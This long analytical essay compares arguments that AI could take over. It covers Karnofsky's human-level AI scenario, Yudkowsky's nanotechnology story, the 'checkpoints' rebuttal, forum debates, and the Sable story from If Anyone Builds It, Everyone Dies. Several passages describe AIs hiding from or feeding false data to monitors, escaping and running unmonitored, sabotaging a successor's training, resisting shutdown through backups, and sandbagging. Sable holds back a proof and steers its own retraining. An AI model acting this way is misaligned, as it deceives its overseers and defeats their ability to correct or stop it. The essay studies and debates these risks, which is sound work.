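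The respondent conceded that people today would need many years to build a nanofactory, but thought this was weak evidence about how long a superintelligence would take. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, are much faster than players who are merely good. Similarly, a sufficiently intelligent AI might need far fewer experiments, because it could begin with a million carefully chosen hypotheses and design its tests to sort through them efficiently. Success in one field, such as nanofactories, fusion or bioengineering, could be enough. The respondent guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots would take between a day and five years.

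This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's scenario, but not of Karnofsky's. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario is so intelligent that the gap between an average person and the best human genius is negligible by comparison. An AI with the ability of a good engineer would need about as many experiments as good engineers do. The respondent was open about this, and the reply was fair because the critic had attacked Yudkowsky too, but it does not answer the F-35 objection to human-level AIs.

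A better answer is that the AIs might not need new weapons. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tries to make the case for AI risk without nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that an arms race could lead militaries to hand over parts of their forces to AI well before anyone builds a fully general system. Hacking a robot army might be easy compared with hacking people's brains, and people would already have designed, tested and built the weapons. Delay also matters less to AIs that behave well while they wait, as Karnofsky's do. On both answers, the danger from human-level AIs depends on what people choose to build. They would be dangerous in a heavily automated world and much less so in the world of 2022.

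The critic's remaining objection was that an AI would find it hard to lead people. Without a body, it would need people to act for it. Leaders such as Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won obedience through their presence, speeches and achievements, and an AI that communicates by text or video would struggle to inspire that kind of loyalty. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him. It could pay people, but governments can freeze money, and if it held territory, it would face blockades and sanctions. Vladimir Putin has far more power than an AI could easily acquire, and he still has trouble imposing his will on neighbouring populations. The critic also wondered where an AI would learn to manage people, since many intelligent humans never do.

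The respondent pointed out that many people in history have held power through a ruler they controlled, although the ruler sometimes stopped obeying. An AI might also attract devoted followers like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Future AIs would get practice during training by reading the whole internet and talking to millions of people.

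Karnofsky's AIs need accomplices more than followers, so Napoleon is probably the wrong comparison. Nintil describes an AI that steals someone's identity, registers a company online and hires a chief of staff. The founder, supposedly a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots, never appears in person. The AI invents colleagues on the company's chat system to make the staff look bigger. The employees work because they get paid, and don't know about the AI. But Nintil mostly agrees with the critic about mass persuasion. Hitler succeeded partly because Germans already shared his sense of national humiliation, and no amount of skill would have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making.

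The robot company still has to build robots. Nintil concedes that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or a good number of general-purpose robots, and is unsure whether anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. Even without nanotechnology, Nintil's AI has superhuman abilities. It resembles a company the size of Google whose staff communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal people. Nintil also supposes that someone has given it the goal of making Earth uninhabitable.

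### Caught and switched off

AIs might lose much earlier than this, as soon as somebody noticed what they were doing. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Gloor (2024) wrote that he had several times missed important developments that he felt he could have foreseen. A reader suggested one that people might be missing now, predicting that AIs slightly smarter than humans would at first be relatively safe and highly controllable because they would have no bodies or legal rights. If they went rogue, the reader argued, people could unplug them.

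The commenter expected at least a few years between the first such AIs and mass-produced robots with good hands, and thought developers could use that time to test very capable AIs extensively without worrying too much about a catastrophic counterattack. The commenter accepted that there could be large economic effects and even local disasters, and ruled out only a serious threat to humanity's survival. This was partly because the commenter expected the AIs to hold back. An AI might persuade someone to create a virus, but the virus probably wouldn't kill everyone, the AI would still need people to maintain its hardware, and if people caught the AI, it would lose any physical fight.

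The commenter also predicted how sceptics of this view would respond. They would say that slightly superhuman AIs could easily manipulate people on a large scale, that radical superintelligence would follow within weeks or months, or that the AIs would quickly invent destructive nanotechnology. The commenter thought all three responses were weak. Each also reintroduces something that a weak-assumption argument is supposed to do without. Mass manipulation is one of Bostrom's superpowers, a leap to superintelligence within weeks is a discontinuity usually explained by recursive self-improvement, and the third response relies on nanotechnology. A defender of the argument may believe all three responses, and may be right. But if human-level AIs can win only with such capabilities, the case for danger depends on the stronger assumptions, and a person who rejects those has no new reason to worry.

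Some people in the discussion answered the objection differently. One thought that AIs could do without robots, since an AI able to get people to do things could run a company the size of a country. The same person guessed that a motivated human team could design a virus that killed at least 90% of humanity. This guess is compatible with weak assumptions because it is about human ability, but the person withheld the details for fear of helping someone make one, so other readers could not assess it. Another participant replied that governments would react to such a virus far more forcefully than they did to COVID, and that other AIs would be watching for the threat.

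A more detailed answer described how a misaligned AI might gain power without robots. It could escape and earn money, perhaps through cybercrime or by charging less than the AI companies, which have to recover the cost of training. Or it could run unmonitored on its developer's machines. The person who proposed this admitted that an escaped AI would probably have little money compared with the leading companies, and no physical force. An AI that stayed inside the company would mainly aim to influence it, and perhaps to interfere with the training of the next model, so that a more powerful successor could take control. In this version, human-level AI only has to survive until a stronger AI can defeat humanity. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since the successor might take a year to arrive, but it still fails if AI levels off near human ability.

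Numbers complicate the question of detection. Another sceptic has compared the first slightly superhuman AI to a single human among a band of wild chimpanzees, whose intelligence would not be enough to put him in charge. That is fair to one AI, but Karnofsky's AIs come in hundreds of millions. On the other hand, a larger conspiracy has more members who might expose it. Suppose that each AI has a small, independent chance *q* of giving the plot away. The chance that *n* AIs all keep the secret is then

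(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a million, a million AIs have about a 37% chance of staying hidden, and 317 million have practically none. This assumes the AIs act independently, but copies of one model would tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so perhaps nearly all of them would keep quiet or a great many would talk. A plot could also involve only a few of the AIs until the last moment. One participant in the discussion suggested that developers could try to make betrayal more likely by rewarding AIs that report the others.

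A weak AI's failed takeover attempt might even leave people safer from later AIs. *The bullseye framework*, a case against AI doom, describes a "warning shot regime" in which an AI wants to conquer the world but can't. If it attacks anyway, it loses, and people respond by guarding against that plan and tightening their monitoring and regulation of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), however, warns that by the time people discover a model's scheming, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. But that warning concerns AIs too advanced for people to notice or understand their bad behaviour. Human-level AIs would have to hide in more ordinary ways, such as by producing more work than anyone could check.

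An AI that expects to lose also has less reason to try. According to a summary of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be easy, and without it AIs face more complicated trade-offs. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100, continued cooperation with people at 30 and shutdown after a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 30%. An AI with a 5% chance should cooperate, however misaligned it is. Karnofsky's AIs would wait until their chances improved, which could happen without any of them getting smarter if people kept giving them more of the world's work and weapons. By the time they attacked, they would still have human-level ability but would hold far more power than any AI of the 2020s, and people would have had many chances to keep them from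 gaining it.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), a Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. Their main argument is that even a superintelligence would have to pass a series of "checkpoints" before it could cause human extinction, and that at each one people could see the danger growing and intervene.

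They begin with how extinctions have happened in the past. Greater intelligence was not the deciding factor: in the Late Devonian, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably cleverer than plants. When one species does drive another extinct, Richards and colleagues write, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the environment. They argue that none of these applies to present AI:

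- To compete with people for resources, AI would need an economy that ran without them, from mining and shipping to chip factories and power plants. Each step towards full automation is a checkpoint.
- AI can't hunt people, but it could kill large numbers of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind, and Richards and colleagues think that everyone should try to stop them whether or not superintelligence is coming.
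- AI's effect on the climate depends on how much energy infrastructure people build for it, since "data centers do not build themselves".

An AI might manipulate people into taking these steps on its behalf. Richards and colleagues recommend countering this the way companies counter phishing, with training and protective software, starting with the scams that already exist. They think an accident involving a flawed, not very intelligent system, such as one connected to nuclear weapons, is more likely to kill millions of people than a rogue superintelligence is.

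The comparison with past extinctions leaves out some risks. An engineered pandemic does not fit easily into any of the three categories, and a takeover need not involve extinction. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humans because it would need them, as humans need plants that produce oxygen. But a superintelligence could depend on humans and still control them, as people depend on wheat and control how it is grown.

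Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each one. The checkpoints include the decision to build a superintelligence, control over the resources it needs, the automation of the economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and the power to shut the AI down. Simpler versions of the argument were already popular. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one", and in 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers.

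Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after, and they think the later ones are unlikely to work. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion with persuasive fakes, and hack into military facilities. It would expect people to try to shut it down, and could store backups in many places or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

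All of these replies depend on how capable the AI is. Swoboda and colleagues say so themselves, since they infer from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that the AI would excel at planning and manipulation. Without that definition, the later checkpoints look much stronger. Human-level AIs might break into a military network, but they might also trip an alarm. They could leave backups in many places, but investigators have found hidden servers before. The checkpoints argument, which Richards and colleagues aimed at superintelligence, is therefore more effective against Karnofsky's scenario than against its original target.

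Swoboda and colleagues consider the earliest checkpoint the most promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous AI before they finish building it and can agree not to proceed. New abilities have emerged in AI models without warning, and tools for looking inside the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement is difficult because companies compete. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading lab joined. These problems come from people rather than from the AI's abilities, so they arise just as much with human-level systems. They also affect the other checkpoints that people pass willingly. In Karnofsky's story, nobody has to miss a warning, because companies and armies automate one job after another for good reasons of their own. The formal argument concludes only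 that people would be able to stop a catastrophe, which doesn't establish that they would do so.

### Which objections also apply to superintelligence

The obstacles differ in how far they depend on the AI being only human-level:

| Obstacle | For human-level AIs | For a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs experiments and data | Serious, since extra researchers would often have to wait for results | Still present, but a better mind might need fewer experiments |
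| New weapons need factories and testing | Serious, unless the AIs take over weapons that people have built | Construction still takes time; design and testing might be quicker |
| AI needs human helpers | Paying accomplices may be enough; mass loyalty is much harder | Superhuman persuasion would help, though Nintil doubts it is possible |
| People may notice and shut the AI down | Serious | Weak, if Swoboda and colleagues are right |
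| Other AIs can stand guard | Serious, unless they join the plot | Weak against an AI far ahead of the others |
| AI that expects to lose has reason to cooperate | Serious until the AIs hold enough power | Disappears once takeover is easy |
| People can decline to build the AI | Depends on recognition and agreement | The same, but only before the AI exists |

Slow experiments and factories would hold back any AI to some degree, so a sceptic who relies on them is arguing against Bostrom and Yudkowsky as well as Karnofsky. Detection, rival AIs and the fear of failure matter most when the AI is weak. Describing a cleverer AI doesn't answer these objections, and they do the most damage to the idea of a lower bound because they could defeat human-level AIs completely without weakening the standard argument.

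None of this makes defeat certain, because the result would also depend on the defences. Nintil argues that the odds can be changed, and would put at least as much hope in better cybersecurity, biosecurity and coordination among the owners of large computing centres as in making AI safe. Ivan Vendrov, who commented on the draft, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by making highway barriers taller. Such defences would be a better investment against AIs of human ability, which might not get past them, than against a superintelligence, which probably would.

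## The dispute over nanotechnology as the example

Anyone who argues that AI could take over has to explain how it would do so. Yudkowsky's usual explanation involves nanotechnology, which many of his listeners do not believe in. Other people who worry about AI have looked for explanations that use only familiar technology. They disagree with him, and among themselves, about whether those explanations support the same conclusion.

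### The 2014 request for takeover stories

In April 2014 Katja Grace asked readers of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources. She asked on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Her post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), drew 123 comments. Her starting example was Yudkowsky's story of the AI that orders proteins and builds nanomachines from them, but she wanted ideas that would be plausible with technology that "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years" and that made little use of advanced nanotechnology or quantum computers.

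Grace said she wanted concrete stories because they would help people prepare and would probably cause more concern than abstract arguments. Her readers disagreed about which reason mattered. The commenter jimrandomh thought it obvious that MIRI wanted to plan defences. Mestroyer thought it obvious that MIRI believed defence was impossible and wanted easier ways to convince people of this, and cited the 15-year limit as evidence. Louie, whom another reader identified as part of MIRI's leadership, assumed Mestroyer was right about Grace's purpose and disapproved of it. Louie thought storytelling gives people a false sense of understanding by drawing their attention to vivid but unlikely scenarios. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, then said he had asked Grace to write the post.

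The 15-year limit restricted the technology a storyteller could use, but not how intelligent the AI could be. An anonymous commenter proposed a "no magic" rule that would restrict the AI as well. Under this rule, the AI could have any skill a human had ever possessed, would never tire or make mistakes, and could do any number of things at once. It could not invent nanotechnology, get rich quickly by cracking the stock market, or take over computers everywhere. This AI is very close to the one Karnofsky assumed eight years later.

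Sceptics found the exercise too easy. Lumifer called it a request for scary stories and said that a serious analysis would begin with a couple of pages of assumptions about the available technology, the AI's hardware and its motives. Another reader suggested setting the story in 1920, with an AI that earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human clerk can compete, and soon the AI does the accounts of every big company and rules the world. The reader's point was that the machines needed to run such an AI would have given everyone cheap arithmetic anyway. A story about an AI exploiting the technology of 2029 has the same weakness if people and companies will have that technology too.

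XiXiDu, the most persistent critic in the thread, asked whether the US National Security Agency could carry out any of the proposed plans. The agency had thousands of clever staff, enormous computing power, secret knowledge of security holes and legal backing. If it still could not take over the world, XiXiDu asked, why would a plan work for an AI that had to acquire these advantages first? Luke_A_Somers replied that the agency could not multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its employees would stray only so far from their official mission. The comparison is a good test for human-level AIs, since an intelligence agency is already a large organisation of capable people. Luke_A_Somers's reply relies on numbers and a shared purpose, as Karnofsky's argument does.

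### Two kinds of lower bound

Yudkowsky did the opposite of what Grace had requested. His 2022 post *AGI Ruin* gives his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. In one scenario from the post, an AI invents nanotechnology and builds microscopic machines that replicate on solar power and then kill everybody. Yudkowsky offers this as a "lower-bound model" of what would happen. The pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the scenario in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

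He claims in the post that a sufficiently intelligent AI with a decent connection to the outside world would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful without human infrastructure. He uses nanotechnology as the example because there are detailed analyses of what physics should allow, and he thinks even the most modest capabilities they describe would be enough. A superintelligence might well find something better, but he cannot say what, because it would be cleverer than he is.

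Karnofsky's argument also sets a lower bound, but on the ability the AI is assumed to have. Yudkowsky takes a superintelligence for granted and argues that it could do at least what his nanotechnology example describes. Karnofsky claims that an AI would need no more than human ability to win. Suppose someone doubts that a professional boxer could knock out an ordinary man. Yudkowsky's approach is like describing a punch that would do it and adding that the boxer probably knows better ones. Karnofsky's is like arguing that an amateur with a year's training would win too.

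Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's arguments are vulnerable to different evidence. If nanofactories turned out to be impossible, Karnofsky's argument would not be weakened, and Yudkowsky could look for another example. Yudkowsky's argument would not apply if AI never exceeded human ability, regardless of which technologies are physically possible.

The example also matters more in Karnofsky's kind of argument. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, classic analyses assume that AIs could win in a wide variety of ways. If so, any single story is only an illustration, and refuting it does little to weaken the case. A human-level AI would have fewer ways to win, so refuting one of them weakens the case more.

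### How secure a minimum nanotechnology is

Nanotechnology can serve as a minimum capability only if a superintelligence could build it quickly. In a discussion of titotal's post, one commenter denied this on practical grounds, despite running a company that was trying to develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The commenter argued that simulations simple enough for computers to run leave out forces that matter greatly at this scale. Some published designs looked sound in such simulations but did not behave as predicted in the laboratory. An AI could not correct the errors by reading more, because some published results are wrong and only new experiments would reveal which. The commenter expected the work to take years, and thought that no existing laboratory could easily do the relevant experiments if an AI wrote to request them.

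Another participant answered with a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but can do no useful experiments. They have 10³⁰ operations of computing for simulations, the same amount that Karnofsky assumed for training one AI. The participant guessed that the group would have about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and that a superintelligence would be more capable. The first commenter thought the group would have no chance, just as a billion years of thought would not reveal how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

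Neither had much evidence for a number. But even 40% is oddly low for a supposed minimum, since it means that someone quite sympathetic to Yudkowsky's idea thought the imaginary team was more likely to fail than succeed. The objection is weaker against an AI that can do experiments, since it might eventually succeed, but it would need time, money and laboratories, much as Karnofsky's AIs would.

### Pandemics as a substitute

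A later exchange on LessWrong dealt directly with the choice of story. It began with *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a post that attacked his claim that engineers could make something like a living cell out of much stronger material. Yudkowsky replied that flesh is weaker than diamond because a structure breaks at its weakest joints, and the forces that hold folded proteins together are so weak that he compared them to static cling. He argued that evolution found nothing better because it works by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other. An engineer can design both together, but Yudkowsky knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel.

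Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had simplified this for his audience. "Talking to the general public is hard", he wrote, and people first need to see that no law of nature makes living things soft. His main qualm was about bone. The bonds in its crystals are about as strong as those in diamond, and bone is weaker for other reasons.

Other readers pointed out that diamond is hard but brittle. One looked up measurements and found that bone is at least as tough as common natural diamond, although some forms of diamond are far tougher than either. A physicist estimated that the best engineered carbon would outperform bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten, a much smaller advantage than the difference in bond strengths suggests. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected diamond to break more easily under a sudden blow, and said that this, if true, would change his view of which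 metaphors were fair. These corrections were useful, but the discussion had moved from whether AI might kill everyone to the toughness of bone.

One commenter suggested using pandemics as the example instead, because arguments about the strength of materials seemed to confuse people or put them off. When the commenter mentioned an AI that produced one pandemic after another, which takes little beyond existing biology, listeners took the commenter seriously and seemed to change their priorities in a good way. The commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky would feel that this example understated the danger.

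Yudkowsky had two objections. The first was that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument. A superintelligence runs on computers that people keep switched on, so it needs its own means of manufacturing before it makes sense to kill them. His examples therefore involve something that can grow and build. He pointed to algae, which are already microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves. He argued that an AI could take them over and use them to build enough computing hardware to keep it running after the humans died.

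He also objected that a milder story might make people think of a Hollywood film in which the heroes defeat the pandemic and hunt down the AI in its hiding place. He wanted the audience to understand that the story was a lower bound and that "in real life you just fall over dead". He faced the same choice of story when he and Nate Soares wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

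A different commenter had already tried a version that answers the first objection. In this story, the AI spares a small group of people and keeps them dependent on it so that they will maintain its hardware and build it new infrastructure, while everyone else dies. The commenter told the story to fewer than ten people who doubted nanotechnology but insisted on a concrete example, and thought these listeners found it more convincing and less like science fiction. The listeners usually understood that humans do not get to win in real life just because they win in films, but fewer came to accept any scenario with a hint of Drexler's nanotechnology. The commenter concluded that it was best not to base the central example on one side of another fierce dispute about future technology.

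The person who first suggested pandemics added that microscopic machines also make people think of films. It might help to have several stories ready, so that nobody mistakes one for the whole argument. In some of these, the AI waits until people have built robots and self-sustaining data centres for their own purposes.

Yudkowsky's reasoning holds for a pandemic alone, since an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose its own power supply. But his objection does not apply to an AI that keeps some workers or waits for automation. An AI could also take over by ruling living people and have them run the power stations, so it needs independent hardware only if it means to get rid of everyone.

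The objection about films is harder to judge because the only evidence either side offered was a handful of private conversations. The objection also assumes that people would certainly lose, which may be true against a superintelligence. But against AIs of human ability, a story in which people have a fighting chance is accurate. Someone who argues from weak assumptions should therefore be content if listeners picture a contest, as long as they agree that people could lose it.

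### Keeping the computers running

XiXiDu had raised the hardware problem in 2014, when dougclow suggested that an AI might need only enough infrastructure to survive and rebuild. XiXiDu replied that continuing to make new and better processors would surely take more people than would remain in the scattered patches of civilisation that survived a biological attack. A storyteller could give the AI nanomachines or an economy run by robots, but XiXiDu thought this would make the scenario "completely artificial" and designed to reach the desired conclusion. Dougclow thought that existing kinds of robots, controlled by a very capable AI, might keep the power and communications on in a few places. The AI would then need a very long time to make new processors, but it would have no human enemies left.

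In 2023 another writer tried to solve the problem without nanotechnology, in an essay answering several sceptics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said there were too many gaps for him to fill in between the training of GPT-5 and the sudden death of his children. Michael Shermer, who edits *Skeptic* magazine, could see no path from AI to extinction, and the economics writer Noah Smith could see no plausible way for chatbots to end humanity. The essayist thought that answering such doubts with nanotechnology was probably a mistake, and that fairly ordinary advances in robots and weapons would be enough if an AI that was very good at strategy controlled them. The essayist argued that lopsided wars are boring, and that the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs required nothing more exotic than sieges, steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease.

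In the essay's main story, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that it does not fully understand. The adviser secretly spreads to rival companies, or joins forces with their AIs, while people still believe the systems are separate. It keeps supplying valuable advances, and the companies that grow nervous and switch it off fall behind. Within a few years, the rival powers depend on robots in their factories and armies. The AI meanwhile feeds false information to the people monitoring it, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to technicians at an Iranian nuclear site. Once the economy can run without people, the AI has many ways to get rid of them. The essayist considered automating the economy the hard part, and wrote that the whole process could take twenty years.

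This story meets Yudkowsky's condition about hardware and requires neither nanotechnology nor rapid progress, but it still requires a superintelligence. The essayist assumed that a vastly superhuman AI would exist soon, and said that the route there from systems like GPT-4 was uncertain and would take too long to discuss. Aaronson's story began with the training of GPT-5, so the essay skipped the first and perhaps largest gap in his story. Smith's doubt was about chatbots, but the essayist answered him with a story about a far more capable system.

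Yudkowsky had complained about a related mistake in 2021, during an online debate with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before superintelligence arrived. He tried to put this in terms both sides could accept, writing that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky replied that this wording makes sense only if both sides expect superintelligence at the same date, which they do not. He called it "a nice try at reconciliation with the imagined Other". He also rejected Christiano's description of the opposing view, in which economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year until the day everyone died.

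Christiano was describing a disagreement, not trying to persuade sceptics with deliberately weak assumptions, but the same problem can arise when someone does try. A writer who drops a premise to persuade sceptics has to find out whether they doubted that premise. The 2023 essay dropped the nanotechnology premise, but at least some of its readers doubted superintelligence.

Two people who argued about hardware in 2025 made more progress because they could question each other. One expected future AI to be so efficient that a single chip might run the equivalent of a human mind, and thought such an AI could take over even if nobody ever invented exotic nanotechnology. The other replied that robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months if it collapsed. This second person thought that if the AIs had not automated the economy first, they might need at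 least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

The first person then proposed a thought experiment. Every human dies at once, leaving an AI about as clever as John von Neumann that runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The AI sends the robots out to scavenge. Each additional chip and panel can run another copy of the AI, and each robot built from spare parts can help to build more. Solar panels work for about thirty years, and chips can last for decades, especially if well maintained. Over time the AIs could develop a simpler way of making chips than the one people use, since human factories aim for low cost and the AIs could accept slow, inefficient machines.

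The second person answered that the electricity grid would fail within days. The first person replied that the solar panel was there for this reason. The second person had missed that detail, and agreed that with the panel the AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully, and that a misaligned AI would therefore threaten humanity's existence.

The AIs would need about 27 doublings to grow from one copy to 100 million. That would take less than seven years if they doubled their number every three months. At one doubling a year it would take 27 years, and by then the solar panels would be near the end of their lives. The AIs could survive with far fewer than 100 million copies, but they would need enough to run mines and factories before the old equipment wore out.

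The amount of hardware each AI needs is equally important. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. By arithmetic speed alone, one H100 could run ten of Karnofsky's AIs, or one at Cotra's central estimate. But if each copy needed a building full of closely connected chips, as the second participant thought a superintelligence currently would, two robots with a solar panel could not keep a copy running.

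This answer to the hardware problem needs no superintelligence, because the AI in the experiment is as intelligent as an exceptional human. But it does not explain how everyone died. The second participant still thought that if the AI could not quickly replace human industry, a takeover would be slow and people would have a better chance of keeping AIs under control. When the first asked why an AI could not gain power as Stalin did, with ordinary human intelligence, the second agreed that a successful takeover would probably look like that. But Stalin already held a senior post in the party, was willing to wait a long time, and did not have to build a civilisation from almost nothing.

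### Forecasts and tactics

Some people prefer the weaker scenario because they expect it to happen first, not as a concession. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the participant who gave the imaginary scientists a 40% chance also thought Yudkowsky's arguments about nanotechnology were mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would already have made humanity obsolete by the time anyone could build an extremely powerful superintelligence. In this participant's view, nanotechnology matters only as one of many answers to people who think that even an arbitrarily clever AI would be harmless without access to nuclear weapons.

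Jimrandomh had put numbers on a similar idea in the 2014 thread. He gave a 30% chance that a dangerous AI's intelligence would be within or below the human range, and a 60% chance that such an AI would have little time to act before people killed it. Together these imply an 18% chance of an AI with at most human intelligence and little time to act. He thought this was enough to make defences worth building, though preventing the AI from existing or reaching the internet would be better.

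Others choose the weaker scenario as a tactic. One commenter on Yudkowsky's views thought the focus on superintelligence was "literally true" but bad for outreach, and had found it simpler and more convincing to explain why people would lose to an AI with an IQ of 110. The commenter argued that coordination is difficult for humans but would be easy for AIs, because they could read one another's source code and share what they learned. Another participant replied that reading an AI's code creates trust only if the reader can verify that the AI runs that code, and that an AI with something to hide has reason to fake it.

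A forecaster and a tactician may tell the same story, but the forecaster needs evidence that the weaker AIs will come first and that people will lose to them. The forecaster would have to reconsider if AI became vastly superhuman without causing trouble on the way. The tactician needs only a premise that the listener will accept, and would still believe in the danger if that premise were shown to be unlikely, because the belief never depended on it.

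The choice of scenario also affects which policies seem sensible. In another discussion of nanotechnology, one commenter argued that the case for AI risk does not require it, and that audiences find Christiano's gradual scenarios easier to follow than Yudkowsky's. A second commenter replied that the measures likely to prevent a sudden takeover are almost entirely different from those likely to prevent a gradual loss of human influence. Others added a third possibility, in which a rogue AI gains the protection of a country that nobody can conquer. They suggested a pause in AI development for the sudden case and an arms race for the case where a country protects the AI. For the gradual case, they thought people would need trustworthy AI assistants and perhaps enhanced intelligence of their own.

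One participant made a rough calculation to show how much speed matters. The participant assumed that an AI could take over in 90 days by doubling its resources every week, and that nine of the ten equally powerful groups of countries able to build such an AI forbade it. The remaining group's AI would start with a tenth of the resources but make up the difference in between three and four doublings, so the bans would delay takeover by less than a month.

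If the doublings took a year each, the same regulation would gain more than three years, and governments could pass new laws as the danger became clearer. Someone convinced by the gradual story might therefore reasonably want to wait until the first accidents to regulate. Yudkowsky's scenario leaves no time for this, so he could persuade that person that AI is dangerous without gaining any support for stopping it in advance.

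## The extinction story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky told a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Both men expect superintelligence and think it would kill everyone. But the AI in their story, Sable, starts with limited power. It has to hide what it can do, escape from the company that built it and gather resources before it can defeat anyone.

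A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares has said that they deliberately limited Sable's abilities to show that the danger does not depend on runaway self-improvement. Critics replied that the story still requires a sudden jump in ability, and that this happens in the opening scene.

### What Sable can do

A fictional company called Galvanic gives its new model a large set of maths problems and lets it think overnight, for sixteen hours, on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI. The makers of a video version quote the book's description of Sable in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three abilities set it apart:

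- Sable has a long-term memory more like a person's, so it can learn things and remember them.
- It speaks English but mostly reasons in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers. AI researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".
- It thinks better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to 200,000 brains that share their memories, as opposed to 200,000 people talking to each other.

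Each GPU produces a hundred vectors per second, so the night's thinking comes to about 1.15 trillion vectors. If a vector were worth one English word, a person who thought at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 16,400 years to match it. (Yudkowsky and Soares give fourteen thousand years, which is right for an even trillion.)

Karnofsky starts with 317 million AIs, about 1,600 times as many as Sable's 200,000 "brains". But he has to assume that his AIs would cooperate, whereas Sable is a single mind on that first night. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need far less hardware, but they have to assume a kind of AI that did not exist when they wrote.

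During the night, Sable thinks about how to think, and its thoughts drift into something like a new language. Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape and installed alarms, but an alarm that should go off does not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to an alarm triggered by thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts, which might miss someone who thinks about electricity and air pressure instead.

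Sable also knows that Galvanic will use its answers to train it further the next day. While it works on the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future versions to have, so that the training will strengthen those thoughts. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because the proof would attract too much attention.

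Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and swap a smaller model the company is preparing for one that suits Sable. Sable experiments with specialised versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, and develops drugs and viruses. A pandemic comes in several waves. Sable becomes vastly superintelligent and nanotechnology appears only after humanity has lost control.

### Why the authors held it back

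On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would then have skipped almost directly to its ending. They consider this entirely plausible, but thought readers would find such a fast story less plausible.

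They make a similar point in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of odd details that nobody would believe in a novel. They set the story close to the present because that made it easier to write, and they say their case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of the book.

The restraint applies mainly to the beginning and middle of the story. If Anyone Builds It describes the ending as Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess, given what is physically possible. Sable's escape comes earlier, so a reader who finds it believable has not yet reached the part they did not try to tone down.

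Sable is also a stronger AI than Karnofsky's. In a LessWrong discussion of the book, one participant described Sable as only moderately superhuman. Another pointed out that the book defines superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction or of steering events. Sable may fall short of that at first, but an AI that can solve the most famous problem in mathematics overnight already surpasses the best human mathematicians.

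### Collier and Harms

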